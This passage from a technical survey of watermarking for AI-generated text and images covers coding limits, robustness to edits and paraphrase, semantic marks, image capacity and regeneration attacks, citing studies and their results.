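To cope with deletions, Christ and Gunn replace each codeword bit with a block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. In a random block of 10,000 bits, one value typically leads by about 100. Random deletions fall fairly evenly across the text, so when the detector divides what remains into equal blocks, each new block mostly overlaps the corresponding original block. Its majority therefore gives the correct codeword bit more than half the time, which turns the deletions into bit flips at a rate below one half. In principle this works for any random deletion rate below 100%. But each block must contain many more bits than there are blocks, so a codeword of 1,000 bits would take well over a million bits of text.

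### Edits that an attacker chooses

An attacker can upset this even spread by deleting words mostly from one part of a text. The deletion guarantee also assumes that the model's word probabilities flip codeword bits independently, which roughly requires varied text with few repeated words. Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, object that this assumption contradicts decades of linguistics research, since earlier words strongly influence later ones. Their code survives a constant fraction of substitutions, insertions and deletions, even if an attacker chooses them.

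The scheme tolerates insertions and deletions by making the order of the tokens matter much less. Each token stands for a position in a hidden codeword. Roughly, a token numbered 17 is evidence that bit 17 of the codeword is a 1, wherever the token appears in the text. Deleting a token removes one piece of evidence and inserting one adds a false piece, but neither edit changes which positions the other tokens stand for. The detector uses the evidence to rebuild a damaged codeword whose remaining errors are ordinary bit flips.

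The vocabulary has to be large because each token must be able to identify a position. In the theorem, the vocabulary's size grows as a power of the security parameter, which sets how hard the mark is to break. Golowich and Moitra note that real vocabularies already have thousands of tokens, and suggest grouping consecutive tokens into larger units if that isn't enough. But if an editor replaces 10% of tokens, a group of five stays intact only 59% of the time, and with fixed groups, a single inserted token shifts the boundaries of all later groups.

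The text also needs an average entropy of at least a constant fraction of the maximum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum is 15.6 bits per token, so prose at 2 bits per token reaches 13% of it. Some such condition is unavoidable, because if only a tiny share of the tokens had any entropy, an attacker could erase the mark by overwriting just those. Finally, the proof assumes that certain simple functions, each of which uses only a few bits of its input, produce random-looking outputs on random inputs. Golowich and Moitra consider this weaker than Christ and Gunn's assumptions.

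A "constant" fraction doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, but it may still be small. The guarantee covers only detection, so identifying a user would take more text. Golowich and Moitra see such marks mainly as a way to withstand changes by honest editors and by people with few resources, such as a student facing an essay deadline, because a determined attacker could train an unmarked model instead.

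### Why one half is the limit for bits

No code can tolerate a flip rate above one half, as the earlier coin-flip example suggested. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for symbols from an alphabet of size q. Above a corruption rate of 1 − 1/q, no mark in the paper's model can be both sound and robust. A sound detector almost never flags a string that someone chose without the key, and a robust one still flags marked outputs after the permitted changes.

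The proof uses an attacker who replaces every symbol with a uniformly random one. Each new symbol equals the old one with probability 1/q, so the share that changes averages 1 − 1/q, and in a long output it rarely exceeds that by much. If the permitted rate of change is slightly above 1 − 1/q, this attack is allowed, and a robust detector must flag the result. But a sound detector must not flag it, because it is a random string independent of the key.

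The conflict remains even if the detector is allowed more false positives. A detector that flags at most a share c of unmarked strings must miss nearly 1 − c of the outputs attacked in this way. With a false-positive rate of 50%, for example, it would miss about half of them.

Below the threshold, a simple scheme works. The key is 10,000 random bits, and the marked output is the key itself. The detector flags any string that agrees with the key in at least 5,500 places. An attacker who may change 4,500 bits can't bring the agreement below that. An unrelated string agrees in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50, so a false positive would have to be ten standard deviations above the mean. The scheme is impractical because the generator always produces the same output, but it shows that a mark can tolerate 45% corruption, and longer keys can bring the tolerable rate arbitrarily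 close to one half.

Francati and colleagues extend the limit to AI outputs by fixing a prompt and treating the model's possible answers as codewords. The limit holds even if the detector knows the prompt. How much it matters in practice depends on the symbols. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 1 − 1/q is 99.998%, and an attacker who replaced every token at random would be left with gibberish. The limit matters much more when the mark consists of bits that an attacker can scramble without spoiling the host.

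### Errors that nobody sees

The threshold is a limit on errors in the coded signal, which may have little to do with visible changes. Francati and colleagues demonstrated this with an image mark that Gunn, Zhao and Song built from a pseudorandom code. The image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, turns 16,384 random numbers, called latents, into a picture. The mark sets the sign of each number, plus or minus, to match one bit of a codeword. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the signs, and gets about 10% of them wrong even when nobody has edited the picture.

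The last column of the table applies the 1 − H(p) formula to all 16,384 signs, as if the errors were independent.

| Change to the picture | Signs wrong | Most bits the signs could carry |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 10% | 8,700 |
| Noise, blur or colour adjustments | up to 26% | 2,800 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 32% | 1,600 |
| Heavy WebP compression | 34% | 1,200 |
| An ordinary geometric transformation (one example) | 48.07% | 18 |

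The mark survived the attacks in the first four rows, although the heavy compression visibly damaged the pictures. The geometric transformation left the pictures looking almost unchanged, but it pushed the error rate close to 50% in more than a thousand test cases, and the decoder failed every time. The attacker needed neither the key nor access to a detector. The transformation moves the content relative to the grid of latents, which noise and compression do not do. This is similar to deleting a bit from a message, which puts every later bit in the wrong position.

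Francati and colleagues acknowledge that errors from such a transformation aren't independent, so the test illustrates the threshold but isn't an instance of the theorem. Some signal also remained at the 48.07% error rate. A provider that had stored the picture's codeword could have detected this signal by comparing the codeword directly with the recovered signs, since 51.93% agreement across 16,384 signs is about five standard deviations above chance. The decoder had no stored codeword and had to search for one, which requires a much stronger signal.

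### Payload recovery from edited text

Kim and colleagues tested their text watermark, SimpleMark, against random word substitutions. At each step, the system puts the 53 most likely tokens in an order set by a key, uses the next symbol of an error-correcting code to choose one, and raises that token's probability within a fixed limit. The decoder recomputes the model's probabilities from the prompt and the text, then picks the message that best fits the text.

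In texts of 300 tokens, recovery of the complete message "exponentially degrades" as the share of replaced words rises. The window formula predicts this kind of decline. SimpleMark computes its keyed order from the previous two or three tokens, so after 30% of tokens change, only 34% of positions are still readable with a two-token window, or 24% with a three-token window. The decoder also computes wrong probabilities for later tokens because it is working from altered text. After such edits, even a mark that started with one perfect bit per token and used a three-token window could carry only about 13 bits in 300 tokens, less than half a user number.

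*Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) encodes the payload as the two coefficients of a straight line, y = a₁x + a₀, calculated in finite-field arithmetic. For a 20-bit payload, a₁ and a₀ have 10 bits each. The system computes x from the key and the preceding token, works out y, and writes its 10 bits into the next 10 tokens by strongly favouring one half of the vocabulary or the other. Each block of 10 tokens gives the decoder one point, and the decoder looks for the line that passes through the most points. Two correct points determine the line, but the decoder needs more to distinguish it from lines that arise by chance.

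The method recovered the complete payload from 98.6% of unedited Llama 2 7B texts of about 200 tokens when the payload was 16 bits, 96.0% when it was 20 bits and 85.9% when it was 32 bits. For two models tuned to follow instructions, the 32-bit rates were only 27.1% and 14.4%, because their stronger word preferences more often override the mark. Allowing for one wrong bit per block raised those rates to 48.9% and 46.6%.

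Janas and colleagues then edited texts with a 20-bit payload:

| Edit to a text of about 200 tokens | Complete payload recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| 9 tokens replaced | about 80% |
| 3 tokens inserted or deleted | about 75% |
| Every block shifted, reader uses fixed blocks | 0% |
| Every block shifted, reader tries every starting point | about 81% |

The substitution result is far from the theoretical limit. When each bit depends on one preceding token, replacing 9 of 200 tokens flips about 4.4% of the bits. At that rate, 200 coded bits could carry about 148 bits of payload. If the model's preference for certain tokens had already flipped 10% of the bits before the edit, they could still carry about 86 bits of payload.

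A single wrong bit spoils a whole block, which causes much of the gap. If 10% of bits flip, an 8-bit block is intact 43% of the time and a 16-bit block only 19% of the time. A 32-bit payload needs 16-bit blocks, and 200 tokens hold only twelve, so about two correct points would remain. An ideal code could carry 106 bits in the same 200 tokens at the same error rate.

A shift damages the fixed-block reader more than any of the substitutions, because every block then starts in the wrong place. That reader recovered nothing from any of 6,507 shifted texts. After a single insertion or deletion a quarter of the way through, it recovered the payload in about 34% of cases, and after one at the halfway point in about 76%, because the blocks before the edit were still aligned. A reader that tries every starting point recovered the payload in 81% to 86% of cases, wherever the edit fell. This works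 because each bit depends only on the key and the neighbouring token, so an intact block stays readable after it moves.

Trying every starting point produces about ten times as many points, and more of them fall on a line by chance. To keep the calculated false-positive rate the same, the reader must require seven points on a line instead of four. Real text can produce more false positives than calculated. When Janas and colleagues ran the fixed-block reader on 6,791 human-written answers, this happened in seven of eight settings. The more flexible reader also does worse on unedited text, recovering 86.9% of payloads compared with 96.0% for the fixed-block reader, so they use it only when the fixed-block reader finds no mark.

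## Attackers who rewrite the output but keep its meaning

The guarantees for edited text hold only if the attacker changes a limited number of words. Rewording an essay can change nearly all of its words and still give the attacker the essay they wanted. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a mark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power can't remove it without clearly lowering the output's quality, and weak if it only has to survive a specified set of changes. The paper proves that no mark is strong against an attacker who can judge the output's quality and make small changes that have a fair chance of preserving it.

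### Another essay that would get the same grade

The proof starts from the observation that if the prompt asked for an essay, the attacker can use any unmarked essay that would earn the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase of the original. Zhang and colleagues measure quality with a function Q(x, y), which scores output y from 0 to 1 as a response to prompt x. The attacker can compute Q, at least for outputs no better than the marked model's own.

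The attacker makes a small random change, keeps it only if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats. This is a random walk among the good responses to the prompt. If small changes can lead from any good response to any other, and the walk doesn't simply cycle, then after enough steps the chance of ending at a particular response hardly depends on the starting point. Those long-run chances depend on the prompt and the kind of change, neither of which is connected to the watermark key. A detector with a low false-positive rate rarely flags text that is independent of the key, such as an essay a person wrote, so it must usually miss the attacker's final text.

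The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the marking method, and the result holds even if the detector sees the prompt. In the basic theorem, the attack succeeds with probability about (1 − α)/2, where α is the false-positive rate. The one-half appears because the theorem's conditions cover only starting outputs of at least median quality. If the conditions hold for nearly all outputs, the probability approaches 1 − α, the most that anyone without the key can expect.

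As the number of steps grows, the information that the final output carries about the payload tends to zero, even for a reader with the key. Suppose that after t steps there is a 99% chance that the output is effectively a fresh draw from the long-run distribution. Only the other 1% can still depend on the payload, so the output carries at most 0.32 bits of a 32-bit user number, and the best possible reader names the right user about 1% of the time. Further steps shrink that 1% exponentially. In the classical game, the best compression attack leaves a positive rate if the attacker's distortion limit is small enough. Here the attacker is limited only by the need to preserve quality, and can remove all information about the payload within that limit.

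Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news texts from Llama 2 7B. The average z-score of a green-list mark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the 1.645 that corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate. Because the average was so close to the threshold, many individual texts were probably still above it. GPT-4 compared attacked texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no strong preference. Averaged over successful attacks only, the scores for three marks were between −0.07 and −0.09.

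### Whether the assumptions hold

Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to be able to judge quality because checking a response is usually easier than writing one. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested this by having people compare 795 altered texts with the originals and then checking whether automatic judges agreed with them. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, scored 77% on F1, a measure that combines two kinds of error and is 100% for a perfect judge. Errors build up as the attacker makes more changes. If only 1% of the accepted changes visibly harm the text, 78% of texts will have at least one such flaw after 150 accepted changes.

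But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make such attacks viable. Zhang and colleagues predicted that progress would favour the attacker. They imagine a model capable enough to satisfy any list of extra conditions, including arbitrary ones that leave only one acceptable response. With only one response to choose from, there would be no entropy left to carry a mark.

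The theorem also assumes that small changes connect all the good responses. Some prompts have only one good response, such as a request for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. Zhang and colleagues reply that nobody could mark the response to such a prompt. Harel-Canada and colleagues raise a harder case, in which the good responses fall into separate groups that small changes don't connect. A request for a story might produce *Star Wars* or *The Lord of the Rings*, and a strict judge would reject the muddled versions in between. Larger changes, or brief dips in quality, might let an attacker move between groups. An attacker who only wants to remove a mark from the wording can stay within one group if it has enough good wordings. A mark could still survive in the model's choice of group, because the rewritten output would belong to the same one.

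The number of steps required is a more practical obstacle. Harel-Canada and colleagues gave a language model an altered text and two possible starting texts, and asked which one it came from. The altered texts came from walks of either 1,000 word-level steps or 100 steps that each rewrote the whole document. One model identified the origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the rest, so the walks had clearly not come close to the long-run distribution. We can infer less about the mark from these tests, because a model needs only one bit of information to tell two stories apart, and the plot can supply it. By the data-processing inequality, an altered text can't reveal more about the payload than about the starting text, but it can reveal far less.

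Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured removal directly, for three marks and seven kinds of change. On average, 26% of walks removed the mark. People then reviewed up to 20 successful walks for each combination of mark and change, and judged more than half of the results worse than the original, which reduces the estimate to about 10%. These averages include kinds of change that an attacker would soon abandon. Sentence-by-sentence changes removed one of the marks in 75% of cases, or 49% after the correction for quality. The results show that random walks are an inefficient way to remove a mark, but a single rewrite by a capable model may weaken it more than hundreds of small steps.

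Someone who has an unmarked model as good as the marked one can use it instead and has no watermark to remove. But the theorem also covers attackers with weaker models. To check that their attacker's model was weaker, Zhang and colleagues had the small model that made the changes write 40 news texts by itself. GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked model's version every time, so the quality of the attacked texts came from the marked model. Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that even a relatively weak unmarked model can reword a text well enough. This is most plausible when a text's value lies in its content, as with a mathematical proof, and less plausible when it lies in the style.

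Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak marks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making low-effort cheating less convenient. Francati and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't specify how much change removes a mark, whereas their own 1 − 1/q threshold does.

### Putting the mark in the meaning

A watermark can survive unlimited rewording only if it is in the meaning of the text. *SemStamp* (2023) puts the watermark in the meaning of each sentence. It uses an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, to place each sentence in a space where sentences with similar meanings are close together. The key and the previous sentence determine which regions are valid or blocked, much like green and red lists. The system generates candidate sentences until one lands in a valid region, and the detector counts the sentences in valid regions. A good paraphrase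 moves a sentence only a little, so the sentence usually stays in its region.

A rewrite that reorders, splits or merges sentences can still disrupt the mark, because each sentence's valid regions depend on the sentence before. *SAMark* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using regions that don't depend on the previous sentence. *SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) scores the document as a whole. Its key is a random direction in the encoder's space. For each new sentence, the system generates 64 candidates and keeps the one that best aligns the sum of all the sentence positions so far with the key. The detector computes the same sum, scales it to a standard length and measures how far it points in the key's direction. Text written without the key scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Reordering intact sentences doesn't change the score.

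Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, apply the idea to single tokens. They sort the vocabulary into clusters by meaning. The key and the clusters of the preceding tokens determine a random draw that usually picks the next cluster, and the model then chooses a token within it. The mark is distortion-free for each token. Swapping a word for another from the same cluster does not damage the mark. Four clusters worked best, and with more than 500 the mark became fragile again. Lengthening the window of preceding tokens from three to eight also weakened the mark, reducing detection from 72% to 15% in tests that masked half the tokens for replacement.

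Ai and He also prove how much detection such robustness costs. Suppose the attacker may replace a text with any other text of the same meaning, and let Q(k) be the probability that the model's output has meaning k. A distortion-free mark then has

miss probability ≥ sum over all meanings k of (Q(k) − α)₊

This is the earlier limit from He and colleagues, applied to meanings instead of exact texts. If a request has 1,000 equally likely acceptable meanings, each has a probability of 0.001. With α at 1%, the bound is zero, so detection may be perfect. With α at one in a million, at least 99.9% of marked outputs go undetected, however long they are.

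The payload has a ceiling for the same reason. If the attacker replaces the output with a random text of the same meaning, the new wording depends on the payload only through the meaning, M. For a payload S and a final output Y, this gives

I(S;Y) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

where H(M) is the entropy of the meaning. The same ceiling applies to a reader who holds the key. At best, ten bits narrow 4.3 billion users down to about 4.3 million. If the model picks one meaning half the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, a distortion-free mark can carry only about 6 bits. An attacker who will accept any essay with the same grade can also switch to another meaning, and then even those bits disappear.

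Longer outputs usually allow more meanings. A text with 16 independent places where the model could make any of four acceptable points has 4¹⁶ = 2³² possible meanings, so it could in principle hold a 32-bit user number. But the user number would then determine what the text says. *SemTrace* (2026), a method for tracing whether language models have used a protected document, for example, encodes each bit as a choice between two factual alternatives, and the reader checks which one a later text implies. Making 32 such choices to encode a user number may be harmless in a short story, but not in a medical leaflet.

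### Detection after paraphrase

Gumma and colleagues compared 14 marks on continuations of 500 news articles. The table shows the share detected at a 1% false-positive rate when the marked model was Qwen3-1.7B. The SemField figures are for a version in which the first sentence determines whether the text will point towards the secret direction or away from it. Ranges show results from two rewording programs.

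| Mark | Unedited | Each sentence reworded separately | Whole text paraphrased | Whole text rewritten by a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.6% | 80–88% | 45% | 11% |
| SynthID | 99.8% | 59–71% | 19% | 11% |
| Gumbel sampling | 99.8% | 62–67% | 34% | 7% |
| SemStamp | 98.2% | 72–80% | 31% | 9% |
| SAMark | 86.2% | 82–84% | 70% | 60% |
| SemField | 99.6% | 95–96% | 86% | 76% |

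Word-level marks become almost useless after a thorough rewrite. SemStamp marks meaning but does no better, probably because such a rewrite also changes how the text divides into sentences. The newer schemes remain detectable much more often. Results were similar for another small model, OPT-1.3B, where SynthID was still detectable in 8% of thoroughly rewritten texts and SemField in 69%.

These tests favour the attacker in one respect, because the rewriting model had 27 billion parameters and the marked model only 1.7 billion. In the theorem, the attacker is weaker than the marked model, and a weak rewriter might reduce the quality of a leading model's text more. But Gumma and colleagues designed the best-performing scheme themselves, and their attackers did not know the key or the detector's results.

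The marks affected text quality differently even before any rewriting. Gumma and colleagues used perplexity as a rough measure of quality, comparing marked text with human writing on the same topics. SemField's perplexity was 0.91 times the human figure and SynthID's was 1.01 times, but another sentence-level mark, AliMark, reached nearly twice the human figure. SemField also needs a lot of computation because it generates 64 candidates for every sentence it keeps.

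PASA's results fall between those of the word-level marks and SemField. In Ai and He's own tests, it detected 54% to 59% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on how much the paraphrase changed the word order. A green list detected 31% to 48% of the same kind of text. PASA's output had a perplexity of 11.4, close to the unmarked model's 12.4.

Results for the same method can differ greatly between experiments. *AliMark* (2026) reports that a green list was detectable in every unedited 12-sentence text, but in at most 0.2% after any of four paraphrasers rewrote them. Gumma and colleagues used three of the same paraphrasers in their tests and could still detect the green list in 45% to 88% of texts from Qwen and 35% to 80% from OPT. The strength of the bias, the length of the text and the number of preceding tokens in the hash can all affect these figures, so neither result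 holds for green lists in general.

Rewriting can also change how often a detector flags innocent text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which marks models that route each token through a few of many specialised components, tested this by running innocent texts through the same paraphraser as marked ones. Paraphrasing reduced detection of marked text to 35% for one model and 57% for another, and the detector flagged at most 1.1% of the paraphrased innocent texts. The paraphrases kept much of the meaning, scoring 0.63 against their originals on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones score 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

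Checking the false-positive rate matters more when text has been translated. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tests 200-token English texts after paraphrase and after translation into German and French, but sets the detection threshold on unmarked English. The paper warns that unmarked German or French might score differently, so a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate in English may have a different rate in those languages. A court or school would need the rate for the language of the text it is examining.

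Mixing marked text with other material can reduce detection more than deleting some of the marked text. When Gumma and colleagues deleted 80% of the sentences at random, this version of SemField was still detectable in 79% to 84% of texts. When they instead added unrelated sentences until they made up 80% of the document, detection fell to between 21% and 29%.

Identifying a user takes much stronger evidence than detection, and none of these figures measures it. Unedited OPT texts have an average score of 4.61 on the correct key. If a provider gave each of 4.3 billion users a separate SemField direction as a key, about 17,000 innocent users' keys would match a text with that score at least as well by chance, counting scores of either sign. After a thorough rewrite, the average score falls to 3.25 and the number of innocent matches rises to about 5 million.

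### What detectors and large samples give away

An attacker without a detector has to guess whether the mark is gone. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of removing it, an attacker who can test 20 attempts and keep any that passes has an 88% chance of success. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiments, average removal rises from 26% to 36% if the attacker can pick the version with the lowest detection score, before any correction for quality. Goedecke expects free public detectors, which some providers will be legally required to offer, to help attackers in this way.

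The detector's answers can also leak the secret. Each yes or no reveals at most one bit about it, but an attacker who chooses the questions well may learn a fixed secret from many answers. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes a defence for image watermarks that combines a fixed secret with a part that changes. The detector's answers depend almost entirely on the changing part, so they reveal practically nothing about the fixed one. An attacker can still learn whether a particular image passes.

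A detector that anybody can run in full, without a secret key, is harder to build. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) shows that one can be built from a digital signature, a digest of the content, and a mark with enough capacity to carry both. The digest must stay the same under permitted changes, but finding different content with the same digest must be infeasible. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, sixteen times as many as a user number. The signature alone would need about 4,300 tokens at the rate Janas and colleagues reported, 24 bits per 200 tokens.

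Having many outputs marked with the same key helps an attacker, even one without a detector, because the same hidden pattern influences all of them while chance variation averages out. Suppose the key makes some word 10% more common. In a sample where the word would normally appear 100 times, 10 extra appearances could easily be chance. In a sample a hundred times as large, the 1,000 extra appearances are ten standard deviations above the expected number. Francati and colleagues note that some earlier attacks on image marks needed either access to the detector's inner workings or many marked and unmarked examples.

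However, an attacker may have enough samples to reveal the pattern and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, design a mark that relies on this difficulty. They assume the attacker can modify the model and see the marked probability of every token, and lacks only the key. The scheme adds random noise to the model's score for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary. It also shifts the scores of a hidden set of k tokens slightly, randomly up or down. They argue that an attacker has to estimate this shift to undo the mark.

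An attacker with unlimited computing power can detect the shift with about k·log d samples, where d is the vocabulary size and k is the number of tokens in the hidden set. If a conjecture about finding hidden clusters in random networks is true, no efficient method can detect it with fewer than about k² samples, provided k is much smaller than the square root of d. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a hidden set of 50 tokens, the formulas give about 540 and 2,500 samples, ignoring constants and some smaller factors. With a number of samples between these two, the attacker would have enough information to detect the shift but no efficient way to do it. Capacity calculations leave out this protection because they put no limit on computing power.

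The protection is limited because an attacker with more than about k² samples may find the shift efficiently. The proof also defines removing the mark as recovering the model's original probabilities, but an attacker can reword the finished text without them.

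## Capacity and removal in images and audio

A 1,000-token essay with 2 bits of entropy per token has about 2,000 bits in which to hide a mark. A one-megapixel colour picture has three million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Each number runs from 0 to 255, and most can change slightly without anyone noticing. Image researchers usually measure the change by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score in decibels that rises as the change gets smaller. At 42 dB, a typical level for an invisible mark, the numbers change by about 2 units each.

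### Millions of bits in theory, hundreds in practice

Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, estimate an image's capacity by counting. Every message needs its own version of the picture, so the payload is at most the logarithm of the number of versions close enough to the original. For a plain grey picture and an average squared change of D₁, their count comes to roughly

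½ log₂(2πe·D₁) bits per number

At 42 dB, D₁ is 4.1 and the formula gives 3.06 bits per number, or about 9 million bits for a megapixel. A very simple code carries about 7 million bits by moving each number by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 units, since a choice among five options carries 2.32 bits. But the reader has to know that the original was plain grey, and almost any edit destroys the message.

Most of that capacity is lost if the information must survive attempts to remove it. If the attacker's budget is a hundred times the hider's, the Gaussian capacity formula gives 0.007 bits per number, or about 21,500 bits for the picture. Petrov and colleagues prefer to calculate the loss from particular edits. On their most pessimistic estimate, a megapixel could still hold about 400,000 bits after heavy JPEG-type compression and about 13,800 after the harshest crop they consider. They computed these rates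 for pictures of 16 × 16 pixels and scaled them up. Each estimate also covers only one edit, so a picture that someone crops and then compresses could hold less.

Current systems carry far less. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that SynthID-O, the version of Google DeepMind's image watermark offered to partners, holds 136 bits. That is enough for four 32-bit user IDs, but only a hundredth of the pessimistic estimate for a cropped megapixel image. The rival systems tested in the paper carry between 32 and 256 bits.

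The design of the networks explains at least part of the gap between theory and practice. To test whether the difficulty of real pictures and edits was the only cause, Petrov and colleagues retrained Video Seal, a watermark from Meta, on a single grey picture with no edits. It learned to hide 512 bits perfectly, but got only 90% of bits right when the payload was 1,024. A much simpler pair of linear networks managed 2,048 bits on the same task.

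Work from before deep learning dominated the field supports the same conclusion. In *Applying Informed Coding and Embedding to Design a Robust, High Capacity Watermark*, Miller, Doërr and Cox hid 1,380 bits in images of only 240 × 368 pixels. Their system had several possible signals for each message and chose one that suited the image, much like binning. The watermarks survived noise, filtering, contrast changes and compression, but none of these edits moves the pixels.

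Petrov and colleagues also built a larger version of Video Seal, called Chunky Seal, which carries 1,024 bits. It read 99.15% of them correctly on average after mild edits such as small rotations and light crops. At that error rate, it would almost never read all 1,024 bits correctly, but an ideal error-correcting code could deliver about 950 bits, enough for nearly thirty user numbers. The network that adds the mark is about 90 times the size of Video Seal's, which makes it slow to run.

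### Training an encoder and a decoder together

Video Seal and SynthID-Image both add a watermark to finished pictures. An encoder network takes a picture and a payload and returns a picture that looks the same, and a decoder network tries to read the payload back. Training applies random edits to the picture before decoding and adjusts the networks until the decoder usually succeeds and the watermark stays invisible. The watermark therefore tends to survive the kinds of edit used in training.

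Google chose this design because one mark can serve all its current and future image models. Checking an image is also fast, which matters because Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with other watermarks on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. The last column of the table applies the 1 − H(p) formula to the results for combined edits at their most severe, as if the errors were independent.

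| Mark | Payload, bits | Bits read correctly, all edits | Bits read correctly, harshest combinations | Most bits that could survive the combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.6% | 89.5% | 70 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 89.6% | 60.5% | 8 |
| WAM | 32 | 90.6% | 71.9% | 5 |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 85.0% | 62.6% | 5 |
| InvisMark | 100 | 79.3% | 52.6% | 0.2 |

Only SynthID-O keeps enough information in the last column to carry a 32-bit user number. It would still need error correction, because even at 99.6% accuracy all 136 bits would be right only 57% of the time. The comparison may favor SynthID-O, because DeepMind chose the edits and trained its own mark against a wide range of them, while the other developers had worked from different lists. Developers can also make a mark more robust by making it more visible. StegaStamp withstood noise and blur as well as any other mark,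 but human raters noticed flaws in its pictures more often than in any other system's.

A larger payload usually makes a mark more fragile. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, studied marks that divide the picture into a grid and give each payload bit its own block. In a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, each block is 64 pixels wide with a 64-bit payload, but only 4 pixels wide with 16,384 bits. At that size, a shift of 4 pixels makes the decoder read every bit from the neighbouring block. JPEG compression works on squares of 8 × 8 pixels, so it processes four of these small blocks together. More training doesn't necessarily help. When Bistroń and Piotrowski trained only the decoder to cope with video compression, it read the marks less accurately.

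### Marking the noise a picture starts from

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) describes a pseudorandom-code mark, one of a family of marks placed in a diffusion model's random starting numbers. The model removes noise from these numbers in steps until an image appears. The numbers determine much of the image's layout, so a provider can mark an image by choosing them, without altering the finished file. The detector usually has to estimate the numbers without the prompt, so the estimate contains errors.

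Tree-Ring, the first well-known watermark of this kind, places a pattern of rings in the starting noise and carries no payload. Gaussian Shading encodes a message in the signs of the noise values, where Gunn, Zhao and Song also put their codeword.

*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) models the path from starting noise to estimate as a channel that flips signs at random, so each sign can carry at most 1 − H(p) bits, where p is the flip rate. Francati and colleagues saw flip rates of up to 26% after noise, blur or colour changes. At 26%, a 32-bit user number needs at least 185 of the 16,384 signs.

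Some signs are more reliable than others. A small error can flip the sign of a starting number close to zero, and *TraceMark-LDM* (2025) found that only about 55% of such numbers kept their sign in distorted pictures. At that accuracy, each one carries less than a hundredth of a bit, so the scheme puts its message in numbers further from zero. Repeating the message also makes it easier to recover, but leaves less room for other information. *OSI* (2026) found that the error rate of individual signs stayed about the same across different amounts of repetition.

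*Gaussian Shannon* (2026) uses an error-correcting code that makes a 256-bit message four times as long, then repeats the result 16 times to fill all 16,384 places. Its main test is whether every bit of the message comes back correctly. *T2SMark* (2025) tries payloads of up to 1,024 bits, and in its standard tests reads about 99% of bits correctly after JPEG compression. *ShapeMark* (2026) still recovers about 85% of bits from attacked pictures with a 2,048-bit payload. A reader would practically never get all 2,048 bits right at that rate, though an ideal code could carry about 800 bits through the same errors.

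Watermarks are still most vulnerable to edits that move the picture, such as the geometric transformation that defeated the pseudorandom-code mark in Francati and colleagues' test. Bistroń and Piotrowski note that the starting-noise marks that best resist such edits carry no message.

Watermarking can also make the pictures worse for individual users. Suppose a provider gives each user one fixed message under one fixed key. With Gaussian Shading, each starting number for that user is then always positive or always negative, so it loses half its normal range. The model's output is unchanged when averaged over all users, but Gesny and Giboulot point out that any one user gets less varied pictures and might be stuck with a poor part of the range. Using fresh randomness for each picture can avoid this.

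Some newer image models generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does, instead of starting from noise. This suggests using a green list, but a detector has only the picture and must turn it back into tokens. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) found that only 2.4% of the tokens come back the same, even when nobody has edited the picture. However, each token in the model it tested consists of at least 32 bits, and 77% of the individual bits come back correctly. The paper's watermark therefore favours certain short patterns of bits instead of certain tokens.

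### Pictures that another model has redrawn

Noise and compression damage an invisible mark but leave part of it in place, whereas regeneration replaces it. A second generative model redraws the picture, keeping the content a viewer would recognise but generating new fine detail from what it has learned about how pictures normally look. The mark is in the original fine detail, where a viewer wouldn't notice a change and nothing requires the model to reproduce it.

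Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, prove a guarantee for pictures that a model has rebuilt from a noisy description of the marked original. It depends on three quantities. Δ is the total distance by which the mark moved the picture, meaning the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. L is the factor by which the description stretches or shrinks that distance, and σ is the typical size of the noise on each number in the description. Any detector with a false-positive rate of α then has

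miss probability ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − LΔ/σ)

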